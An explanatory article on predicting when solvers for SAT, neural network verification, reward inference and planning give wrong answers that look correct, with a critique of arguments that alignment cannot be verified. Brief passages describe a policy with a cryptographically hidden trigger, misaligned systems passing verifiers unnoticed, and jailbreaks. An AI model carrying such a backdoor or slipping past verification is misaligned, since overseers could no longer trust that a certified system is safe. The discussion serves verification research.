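# Predicting when practical solvers for hard problems in AI alignment will silently fail

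## What is a silent failure?

A silent failure occurs when a program returns a wrong answer that looks exactly like its right ones. A program can also fail by running out of time or memory, but then its user knows that there is no answer. Both kinds of failure can occur in programs for hard problems, which have no known method that solves every case in a reasonable time, although programs solve many cases every day. Three such problems matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend: proving that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, inferring what a person wants from what they do, and planning. Researchers would like to know in advance which cases will produce silent failures, but so far they can predict running times much better than wrong answers.

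The standard example of a hard problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a list of clauses, and the task is to decide whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that at least one alternative in every clause holds. For example, the clauses (1) *x or y*, (2) *x or not y* and (3) *not x or y* form a satisfiable formula, because all three hold when both variables are true. Adding (4) *not x or not y* makes the formula unsatisfiable. If x is false, clause 1 requires y to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. If x is true, clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false.

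Each of these two formulas is an *instance*, one concrete case of the problem, and a program that tries to answer instances is a *solver*. Two variables allow four assignments, which a person can go through by hand. Three hundred variables allow 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. SAT is *NP-complete*: anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, which places SAT in the class NP, and every other problem in that class translates into it. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, whether or not its own solutions are easy to check. (Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case, and average-case complexity is a separate study.)

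A solver is *complete* if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. Here, it is *sound* if it never reports that a formula has no solution when one exists. A program that only outputs "unknown" would be useless, but it would still be sound, though not complete.

### Why a wrong "no" is harder to catch

A *certificate* is evidence that comes with an answer and that a simpler program can check. For "satisfiable", the certificate is the assignment itself, which can be checked in one pass through the clauses. For "unsatisfiable", the certificate has to rule out every assignment. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a two-step certificate for the four-clause formula: clauses 1 and 2 imply *x*, and *x* together with clauses 3 and 4 gives a contradiction. Larger formulas may not have such short certificates.

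Cook and Reckhow made the question precise in 1973, and *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* sets out their formulation. A proof system is a fast program A that takes a formula f and a string z, such that f is unsatisfiable exactly if some z makes A accept. The string z is the proof, and it can be any length. Complexity theorists conjecture that for every proof system, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof. This unproven conjecture is equivalent to the conjecture that NP differs from co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. It is again about the worst case. Many formulas that arise in practice have proofs of manageable size, and since 2016 the annual SAT competition has required solvers in its main track to output them.

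A user who gets the answer "unsatisfiable" without a proof has nothing to check. Philipp found a case where this answer was wrong in z3, a solver that handles formulas about numbers and sets as well as true-or-false variables. The formula asks for a set B that contains only numbers from 0 to 3, includes 0, and whose union with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but z3 in its default configuration returned "unsatisfiable" in every version Philipp tried. The same part of z3 also returned "satisfiable" for a formula with no solution, but a user can detect that error by asking for the solution and substituting it into the formula.

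A *silent failure* is a wrong or unsupported answer that looks like an ordinary one. A *visible failure* is a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown". A solver's *failure region* is the set of instances on which it fails in either way. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use the words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, reserves "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, and calls a failure without warning an "unsignaled failure".

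### Three tasks and what a wrong answer costs

A *neural network verifier* tries to prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The usual property is robustness. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance by a network f, an input x₀ with correct class y, and all inputs x within a distance ε of x₀. The network gives each class k a score f_k(x), and the margin μ(x) is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x₀ exactly when μ(x) is above zero for every input in the set. Verifiers search for a violation, so SAT means that a counterexample exists and UNSAT means that the property holds. UNSAT is the answer users want, but verifiers usually give no evidence for it, and a wrong UNSAT can lead people to deploy an unsafe network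 that has been certified as safe.

The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers but not missing ones. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a correct verdict earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to prove it, because only that claim can be checked. Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. General-purpose software verifiers also give both missing and wrong answers on neural network code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), most runs on a benchmark of 912 programs ended without a verdict, and 3 per cent of the results were wrong. Two tools, CBMC and Pinaka,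 raised 203 false alarms between them. A third, PeSCo, passed ten unsafe programs as safe. Those ten errors are more worrying, because a false alarm at least reports a bug that someone can look for.

*Reward inference*, also called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates what an agent or person is trying to achieve from their behaviour. The solver receives a description of an environment and records of what an expert did there. It returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, under which the expert's behaviour was the best available. Many reward functions pass this test. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every course of action optimal. Checking that the answer fits the data is therefore possible, but gives little evidence that the answer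 is right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, wanted inferred rewards partly to build agents that act on them. The harm from a mistake appears later, when an agent with the wrong reward competently pursues the wrong goal.

A *planner* looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) observes that a plan is its own certificate, because a checker can execute it step by step. To certify that no plan exists, *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) uses a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. For a robot that must leave a locked room when the key is outside,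 this could be the set of states in which the robot is inside, the door is locked and the key is out of reach. For most important planning formalisms, such a certificate can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

A false "no plan exists" can do damage. Security testers use planners to look for ways into a computer network, and according to *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* they consider the system safe if there is no plan for intrusion. Someone who asks for a safe way to do a job, and is wrongly told there is none, may settle for an unsafe one. The organisers of the first planning competition on unsolvable problems disqualified a planner from a whole domain for one false "unsolvable", because they thought the temptation to guess was strong.

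A planner can also return a plan that passes a step-by-step check but fails when executed, because the check relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examines planners that search inside a learned simulation. The test executes the current plan after every round of the search to see whether the planner finds a working plan and then replaces it with one that fails. This happened often enough that seven of the thirteen combinations of simulation, task and planner needed repair. On all 82 problems that allowed a comparison, the failing plan had scored better in the simulation than the working one.

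### Where silent failures come from

The most familiar source of silent failures is an error in the solver's code or arithmetic. Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs. *Verifying the DPLL Algorithm in Dafny* (2019) cites an experiment in which Brummayer and others fed randomly generated inputs to leading SAT solvers and found that many had bugs, some of them affecting soundness. Philipp's faults in z3 are also examples, as is a fault in clasp, a solver for logic programs, which returned "unsatisfiable" for a program with two valid answers.

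Rounding can cause a subtler failure, in which the verdict is wrong even though the code faithfully implements a correct proof. How a computer rounds numbers depends on the precision and order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These tools bound what the network would compute with exact numbers, but users run the rounded version.

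A second source is an incomplete method that gives a definite answer. *Newbe question about searches*, posted by Trappmann in 2021, asked the developers of the planner Fast Downward about a sliding puzzle. The planner's best solution took 112 steps, though Trappmann knew of solutions under 80. Yet several of the planner's searches had ended with the line "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" Malte Helmert explained that once the planner has one solution, its later searches look only for better ones, and many of them use methods that can miss a better one. The line therefore meant only that this approach had found nothing better. The planner's numeric exit codes are more precise. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists 11 for "provably unsolvable" and 12 for a search that ended without a solution, and Trappmann's searches had returned 12. But only one search method currently uses code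 11, so with any other method the user cannot tell from the code whether the search was exhaustive.

Approximations can also fail silently by stopping too early. Planners and reward-inference methods often compute long-run values by repeated refinement, and a small last step is weak evidence of a small error. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. The total is exactly 100. A common routine starts from an estimate of 0, repeatedly replaces the estimate v with 1 + 0.99v, and stops when the change falls below 0.01. It stops at about 99, so the error is near 1, a hundred times the tolerance, and the output doesn't show it. If two options differ in value by less than this error, the routine may rank the worse one first.

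Finally, a solver can give the correct answer to a wrongly stated problem. Avižienis and colleagues count this as failure too. By their definition, a system fails if it violates its specification, and also if it meets a specification that describes the intended function badly. Reward inference is especially prone to this, because every method contains a model of how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes explicit that if this model is wrong, the computation still has a well-defined result, but that result need not be the person's actual reward. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of healthcare records that omit something the clinician saw. The omission makes a sensible treatment look poor, and the inferred reward may mislead.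 Standard methods also assume that people notice everything, so a driver who hits a traffic cone through inattention looks like one who does not mind hitting cones. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) sets out to remove this assumption.

Sources of silent failure can combine. Sundance, a solver that emits proofs, ignored commands in its input that open and close temporary assumptions. When a script's only contradiction was among assumptions already withdrawn, Sundance wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" with a proof. Philipp ran the proof through a formally verified checker, which correctly accepted it, because the proof was a valid refutation of a problem the user had not posed. Certificates are a strong defence against bugs and overconfident search, but a much weaker one against a misstated problem.

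### Two forecasts

Before running a solver, a user might want to know whether it will finish in the time available and whether any answer it gives will be right. Most research has addressed the first question. The main tool is the *empirical hardness model*, a statistical model that predicts a solver's running time from features of the instance that are quick to compute. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) reviews and compares many such models. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a system that chooses among SAT solvers, also predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, but only to combine two models of running time, one fitted to satisfiable formulas and one to unsatisfiable ones.

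Researchers in network verification also sort problems by how long a solver takes. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designers ran a leading verifier on 10,000 properties for each of six networks. They then grouped the properties by whether the verifier finished within 10, 100, or 1,000 seconds or timed out.

The imbalance exists because a clock records the running time of every run automatically, while a model of correctness needs the true answers, which are usually unknown for difficult instances. Troxell and colleagues report that when no tool in the verification competition finds a valid counterexample, the organisers treat the network as robust, assuming that the tools are sound. A forecast of correctness would have to test that assumption.

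Running time is also a doubtful substitute. The formula that z3 failed on has three short constraints, so nobody would have expected trouble from its size. A user can sometimes measure how often a solver goes wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* does this by executing a planner's plans on about 50 separate problems, but it found no score that identifies individual bad plans. Even the measured rate holds only while later problems resemble the ones tested. A difference between the instances in testing and those in use is called *distribution shift*, and it can make both forecasts unreliable.

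## Does a hardness proof mean a tool will fail in practice?

The crudest way to predict that a solver will fail is to point out that its problem is NP-hard. Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³, and P is the class of problems with a fast method. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. Every fast program must then fail on infinitely many instances, because if it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could fix it by adding a table of the right answers.

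A hardness proof leaves open which instances are hard in practice, how common they are, and at what size the trouble starts. The hardness it proves is a property of the whole infinite collection of instances, not of any single instance. For any one formula, either a program that always prints "satisfiable" or one that always prints "unsatisfiable" gives the right answer immediately.

PSPACE-hardness is the corresponding idea for problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning in its standard form, where a state is a list of true-or-false facts, is PSPACE-complete. Even a "yes" answer to a planning problem may have no short certificate. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution takes about 18 quintillion moves. We know without searching that a solution exists, though, so this instance is easy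 if the question is only whether there is a plan.

### How small can the failure region be?

*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects some limits that complexity theory puts on how rarely a fast program can fail. If a fast deterministic program for an NP-hard problem erred on only polynomially many inputs of each length, P would equal NP. Somewhat higher limits on the number of errors, such as n^(log n), would also have consequences that few theorists believe.

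These allowances are tiny compared with the 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits. None of the results rules out a program that errs on 2^√n of those inputs. For inputs of 10,000 bits, that is one error in every 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ inputs, which is far too rare for random testing to find.

Hemaspaandra and Williams also describe a trick that shows that such counts can mean little. Their example takes a SAT formula written in 100 bits and appends 10,002 ones. If the same rule pads formulas of every length, the padded problem is still NP-complete. But hardly any strings of 10,102 bits end in 10,002 ones, and the right answer for the rest is "no". A program that always prints "no" is therefore wrong on at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰¹⁰² strings, but those include every satisfiable formula that anyone would submit.

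The same limits apply to programs that answer "don't know" instead of making mistakes. They constrain the size of the set of inputs on which a program fails, but not how many of those failures are silent rather than visible.

### Errorless and erring heuristics

What matters to a user is the instances that actually turn up. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, make them part of the problem. A *distributional problem* is a pair (L, D), where L is the question and D gives, for each size n, a probability distribution Dₙ over inputs. Write L(x) for the right answer on input x and A(x) for the program's output. There are then two ways for a program to be good on most inputs:

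- An *errorless heuristic* with failure probability δ always outputs either L(x) or the symbol ⊥, meaning "don't know", and the probability that A(x) = ⊥ is at most δ when x comes from Dₙ.
- An ordinary *heuristic* with error probability δ outputs an answer that differs from L(x) with probability at most δ.

The distinction between errorless and ordinary heuristics makes the distinction between visible and silent failure precise. An errorless heuristic fails only visibly, while an ordinary heuristic can have the same failure rate without its output showing which answers are wrong.

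Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that a timeout can be treated as a "don't know", because a program that is fast on average can be converted into an errorless heuristic, and vice versa. They say that a program runs in polynomial time on average if the probability that it needs at least t steps is at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial p and some ε above zero, so longer runs must be correspondingly rarer. Stopping such a program after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps, and outputting ⊥ ("don't know") if it has not finished, gives an errorless heuristic that outputs ⊥ with probability at most δ. Conversely, if an errorless heuristic accepts δ as a setting and slows down only polynomially as δ shrinks, then running it with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, until it outputs something other than ⊥, gives a program that is fast on average.

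(The mean running time would be a poor definition. Suppose a program takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, which takes 2ⁿ. The exception adds only 1 to the mean. On a machine that squares all running times, it adds 2ⁿ.)

A program's visible failures become silent if it replaces every ⊥ with a definite answer. If it chooses that answer by tossing a coin, it guesses right half the time, and its failure rate falls from δ to δ/2. A test that scores only accuracy would therefore rank the guessing program higher, although all its remaining failures are silent.

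The opposite conversion, from a heuristic that can err to an errorless one, can be much harder. Consider random formulas with three alternatives per clause and ten times as many clauses as variables. Almost all of them are unsatisfiable, so a program that always prints "unsatisfiable" is a heuristic that is almost always right. An errorless heuristic would have to prove most of these formulas unsatisfiable and never give the wrong answer on the rare satisfiable one. The fast methods in Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey do this only when the number of clauses grows faster than n^1.5, where n is the number of variables. For a million variables, that is roughly a billion clauses, compared with ten million in this example.

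Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that any NP problem is hard on average over instances that a fast program could generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that one broad family of techniques cannot be used to prove this unless another standard conjecture is false. An NP-hardness proof therefore doesn't establish that instances from any realistic source are hard on average.

Worst-case and average-case hardness can coincide if the distribution over inputs can be anything. Levin, and later Li and Vitányi, used a distribution that favours inputs with short descriptions. Under it, a fast heuristic with an error probability of at most 1/n³ can be wrong on only finitely many inputs. This is because "the first n-bit input on which this program errs" is a short description, so for large n the distribution gives that input a probability above 1/n³. A heuristic is therefore not necessarily safe on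 instances that are simple to describe.

### Catching a false "yes"

A user can expose some errors even when a solver answers only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", without an assignment as evidence. After a "satisfiable", the user sets the first variable to true, simplifies the formula and asks again. If the answer is now "unsatisfiable", the user tries false instead. The user repeats this for every variable, asking at most two further questions for each, then substitutes the resulting assignment into the original formula to check it. This technique is called *self-reduction* because it answers a question about one formula by asking about smaller ones.

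The program might wrongly call the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the previous section satisfiable. Setting x to either true or false leaves the clauses *y* and *not y*. If the program calls both remainders unsatisfiable, it has contradicted its first answer. If it calls either one satisfiable, the user sets x to that value and finds that both values of y violate a clause. No sequence of wrong answers can lead to a satisfying assignment, because there isn't one. But the user can't tell from a failed check alone which answer was wrong. When the check fails on some other formula, that formula may be satisfiable and the error may be in a later answer.

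A false "unsatisfiable" stops the procedure at the first question. The user could ask about the smaller formulas and hope for a contradiction, but a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" will never produce one. To expose the error, the user would have to find a satisfying assignment, which means solving the instance. In network verification, the procedure therefore misses false UNSAT answers.

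### From hardness to limits on alignment

Several authors have argued from hardness theorems that nobody can reliably verify an AI system's alignment. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers a verifier that labels systems "aligned" or "unaligned". The verifier should be sound (never passing a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and tractable (running in polynomial time). Agarwal argues that any two of these are achievable together, but not all three. A verifier that gives up tractability times out, and one that gives up completeness leaves some aligned systems uncertified, but only one that gives up soundness can silently pass a misaligned system.

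Agarwal argues, in part, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. For ordinary feedforward networks, this follows from the NP-completeness of verification, so it is a worst-case result and depends on P ≠ NP. Verification is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, but Agarwal accepts that deployed language models can't do this, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Agarwal also grants that exact verifiers are practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers.

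The other part is a theorem that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, supposedly even if P = NP. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries finitely many inputs may miss the difference. But under Agarwal's definition the verifier receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. If P equalled NP, a fast program could likewise read a network's weights and decide whether any given linear property holds on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem is a useful warning for people who can only test a system from outside, but it doesn't apply to verifiers that can read the system's parameters.

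Agarwal's experiment uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. A quick method that passes ranges of values through the network certified up to 49 per cent of the square, but was inconclusive at 64 per cent and above. The inconclusive results reflect a weakness of the quick method. Thirty-two units of this type divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each, so an exact verifier could settle the question by checking the corners of every region.

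*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments that safe AI is impossible, one of them about how hard it is to verify safety. Yao takes a Boolean formula with m variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. The policy is perfectly safe if the formula is always true, and otherwise fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs. Checking perfect safety is therefore co-NP-complete, again in the worst case. The same holds if the user tolerates an error rate below 2⁻ᵐ.

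Yao's proof does not support the conclusion that a tolerance of one in a billion is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system. The proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, and one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is at most 29. Such a policy has at most 537 million inputs, few enough to test one by one. For any m, about three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. This takes a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with m. The result holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones.

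In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) asks whether an AI system can check that it has understood its rules. Young's model has ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. Deciding whether some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint is NP-complete, because any SAT formula can be translated into this form by turning its variables into terms and its clauses into constraints. Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot be verifying its interpretation completely.

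That inference holds only if the instance is hard, and Young's own example is easy. It has three terms, "helpful", "honest" and "privacy", each with two possible meanings, and two constraints. If "helpful" means doing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean keeping no record of conversations. If "honest" means actively correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Each constraint links only two terms, and SAT with two alternatives per clause can be solved quickly for any number of variables. Young recommends writing rules in a form that a system can check by simple step-by-step deduction, which implies that the difficulty depends on how people write the rules. Since more than one combination works, a consistent interpretation may not be the intended one.

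Yao and Young both anticipate the objection that typical instances may be easy. They reply that safety depends on the worst case, because an adversary, or a capable AI system itself, will search for it. But the worst-case input to a network is different from the worst-case network. Someone who attacks a deployed network chooses its inputs, and a sound verifier has already covered every input in the stated set. The hardness theorems concern the choice of network, so they matter if an adversary can influence its design. Yao describes such a case, a policy with a cryptographically hidden trigger. A sound verifier would time out or return "unknown" on that policy. This failure would be visible, and it would do harm only if people deployed the network anyway.

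Young's reply is stronger because a user's prompt can be part of the instance the system has to interpret. Young compares jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, to hard instances found by an attacker. A successful jailbreak shows that the model behaved wrongly, but it isn't evidence that the right response would have taken a long computation.

A fast enough solver would remove the NP-hardness from all three arguments, but it would not remove a lower bound that Nayebi presented at the 2026 AAAI conference. The bound is on how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement about a set of objectives. With enough objectives or participants, even agents with unlimited computing power must communicate a lot, because they lack information about each other.

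### The reply from practice

SAT is the usual example of an NP-hard problem that tools can often solve in practice. According to Hemaspaandra and Williams, modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas, yet they handle a huge variety of industrial ones. Engineers used them to help validate parts of the Intel Core i7 processor. Industrial formulas evidently come from a small, highly structured part of the space of all formulas.

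This is good evidence against reading NP-hardness as a prediction of failure, but it may not apply to instances from other sources. People would also like to solve formulas that encode the factoring of a product of two large primes, but solvers cannot do it, and the security of some encryption depends on that. Experiments are needed to determine whether the networks people want to verify are more like processor designs or more like factoring.

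The success of SAT solvers also mainly means that they finish in time. A solver can still give a wrong answer on an easy instance, as z3 did when it reported that a satisfiable formula was "unsatisfiable". A hardness theorem would not have helped anyone find that formula.

### When a hardness conjecture falls

Conjectures about hardness can be wrong, and two well-known ones were disproved in October 2026. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers had adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and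 Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm.

The way this result was found is a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence. Researchers had translated both problems into a question about triangles in graphs to show that the triangle question was hard. When a faster method for a version of that question appeared, the same translations gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems, but not for SAT.

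The practical gain is close to nothing. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the running time, even if the new method adds no overhead. The input would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the running time to halve.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents that had not brought an answer any closer. On 28 November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished results but still referred to P versus NP as something AI might solve.

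A related conjecture did become a theorem that month. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof shows that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a quantity defined on an n-by-n table of numbers, needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This bound eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but n may have to be large first. If c were 1, with natural logarithms, the bound would be smaller than n², the number of entries in the table, until n reached about 3,000.

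## Why are some instances of a hard problem easy and others hard?

A hardness proof does not identify any particular hard formula, so to learn which formulas are hard, researchers timed solvers on large numbers of random ones. The standard way to generate them is *random 3-SAT*. For each of m clauses, a program picks three different variables out of n and negates each one with probability one half. Every clause therefore has three *literals* (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. The ratio m/n is called the *clause-to-variable ratio*.

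### The switch and the peak

In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported that the hardest random instances of several NP-hard problems lie on the border between instances that almost always have a solution and instances that almost never do. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found the same pattern in random 3-SAT a year later. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) reproduces their curves for formulas with 50 variables. As the ratio of clauses to variables rises, the share of unsatisfiable formulas climbs steeply, and the median solving effort peaks close to the point where half the formulas are unsatisfiable. In experiments, formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at a ratio of about 4.26.

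The solver behind these curves was DPLL, which guesses a value for one variable and simplifies the formula. If a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true, so DPLL sets it and simplifies again, a step called *unit propagation*. If a clause has no literals left, DPLL goes back to an earlier guess and tries the other value. At low ratios most guesses leave some solution intact, and at high ratios a contradiction turns up after a few guesses. Near the switch, solutions are rare or absent and contradictions appear only deep in the search.

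A switch of this kind also occurs in problems that are not NP-hard. With two literals per clause, it comes at a ratio of exactly 1, and fast methods solve every instance on both sides of it. How fast the peak in solving time grows with n matters more. Mu and Hoos, in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, measured this growth for formulas at the switch. For three complete solvers, the median solving time grew by about 3 per cent with each extra variable, doubling about every 21 variables.

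Local search solvers were much faster than complete solvers on formulas that have a solution. They start from a random assignment and repeatedly change variables to reduce the number of violated clauses. Their median time grew roughly as the cube of the number of variables. For satisfiable formulas with 500 variables, the fitted curves give about 40 seconds for march_hi, a complete solver, and 0.04 seconds for WalkSAT, a local search solver. But local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

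Until October 2026, most theorists assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Two papers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then refuted it with algorithms that run in slightly less than exponential time. This makes no difference to anyone running a solver, because the new algorithms are faster only on impossibly large formulas. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and estimated that it overtakes the best earlier algorithms on general formulas at about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. A weaker conjecture, which would rule out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), remains plausible according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

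### Counting solutions

A short calculation shows that there must be a switch somewhere below a ratio of 5.2. Fix any assignment. It violates a random clause only if all three literals come out false, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

E[Z] = 2ⁿ(7/8)^m.

The probability that a formula has at least one solution is at most the expected number of solutions, E[Z]. So if E[Z] shrinks towards zero as n grows, almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable. This happens when m/n is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.19.

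The experiments put the switch much lower, at 4.26 clauses per variable, because the average number of solutions is a poor guide to the typical formula. Many formulas have no solutions, and a few with exponentially many dominate the average. With 100 variables and 426 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 250,000. Yet an equation fitted by Mu and Hoos puts the point where half of the formulas are satisfiable at about 429 clauses for this size, so close to half of the formulas with 426 clauses have no solution. The satisfiable ones must average around half a million solutions each, and Gomes and Walsh warn that the distribution is highly skewed even among those. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 5, the expected number is still above 100 billion, although practically every such formula is unsatisfiable.

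The skew arises because solutions come in groups. Suppose an assignment satisfies a formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses. Each clause then has one of seven patterns of true and false literals, and three of the seven have only one true literal. On average, about 183 clauses therefore depend on a single variable, which is an average of fewer than two clauses per variable. By chance, about 16 of the 100 variables have no clause depending on them, and changing any one of these gives another solution.

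The same effect makes test formulas unusually easy when they are built around a known solution. A tester can choose an assignment first, then generate random clauses and reject any that the assignment violates. This guarantees a satisfiable formula, but the method favours formulas with many solutions, and Gomes and Walsh report that local search solves the formulas it produces much more easily than ordinary satisfiable formulas of the same size.

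### Where the threshold lies

The *satisfiability threshold* is the ratio at which large random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that such a ratio exists for every clause length k, and proved it for k = 2. Friedgut showed in 1999 that the switch becomes arbitrarily abrupt as n grows, but his result left open whether the ratio at which it happens converges to a fixed value.

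Physicists predicted the threshold's location with the *cavity method*, which they had developed for disordered magnets. The method estimates how many groups of solutions remain as clauses are added, and it puts the threshold for 3-SAT at about 4.267. Ding, Sly and Sun (2022) proved in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* that the threshold exists and equals the physicists' value if k is large enough, but they did not specify how large. The upper bound, which is the easier half of their argument, needs k to be at least 3,269 as written.

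The case of 3-SAT remained unproven until 2026. Abbe and Montanari had proved that the location of the switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable must settle as n grows if the width of the switch is at most n/(log n)^(1+δ) clauses for some δ above zero. Carenini, in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, first came close by improving the bound on the width from n/log log n clauses to n/log n, up to a constant factor. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, recounts that Carenini's next paper reached the required bound for every k from 3 upwards. An OpenAI model found a different proof shortly afterwards, and Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

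The 3-SAT threshold exists, but nobody has proved its exact value. In October, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) lowered the best upper bound from 4.4898 to 4.268 with a computer-checked proof. A month later, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) lowered it to 4.26678429403, which is the cavity prediction. The lower bound is still 3.52, which comes from analysing simple algorithms that find solutions at lower ratios.

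The prediction may be slightly too high. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (Lundow and Markström, 2017) reports detailed simulations that put the threshold at 4.262 at most, if a plausible assumption about how the data change with n is correct. The difference is about five clauses per thousand variables, which matters for the theory of disordered systems but hardly matters to someone using a solver.

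For large random formulas, the ratio of clauses to variables predicts whether a formula is satisfiable better than it predicts how hard the formula is to solve. A program that printed "satisfiable" for ratios below 4.2 and "unsatisfiable" for ratios above 4.3 would almost always be right, but it would give no warning when it was wrong.

### Frozen variables and clusters

The *backbone* of a satisfiable formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. Gamarnik calls these variables frozen. Adding a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable exactly when the clause's three variables are all frozen at values that make its literals false. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/2n)³. With half the variables frozen, the probability is 1/64, so the formula stays satisfiable for at most about 64 more random clauses on average, whether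 it has a thousand variables or a million. Large backbones can therefore occur only just before a formula becomes unsatisfiable.

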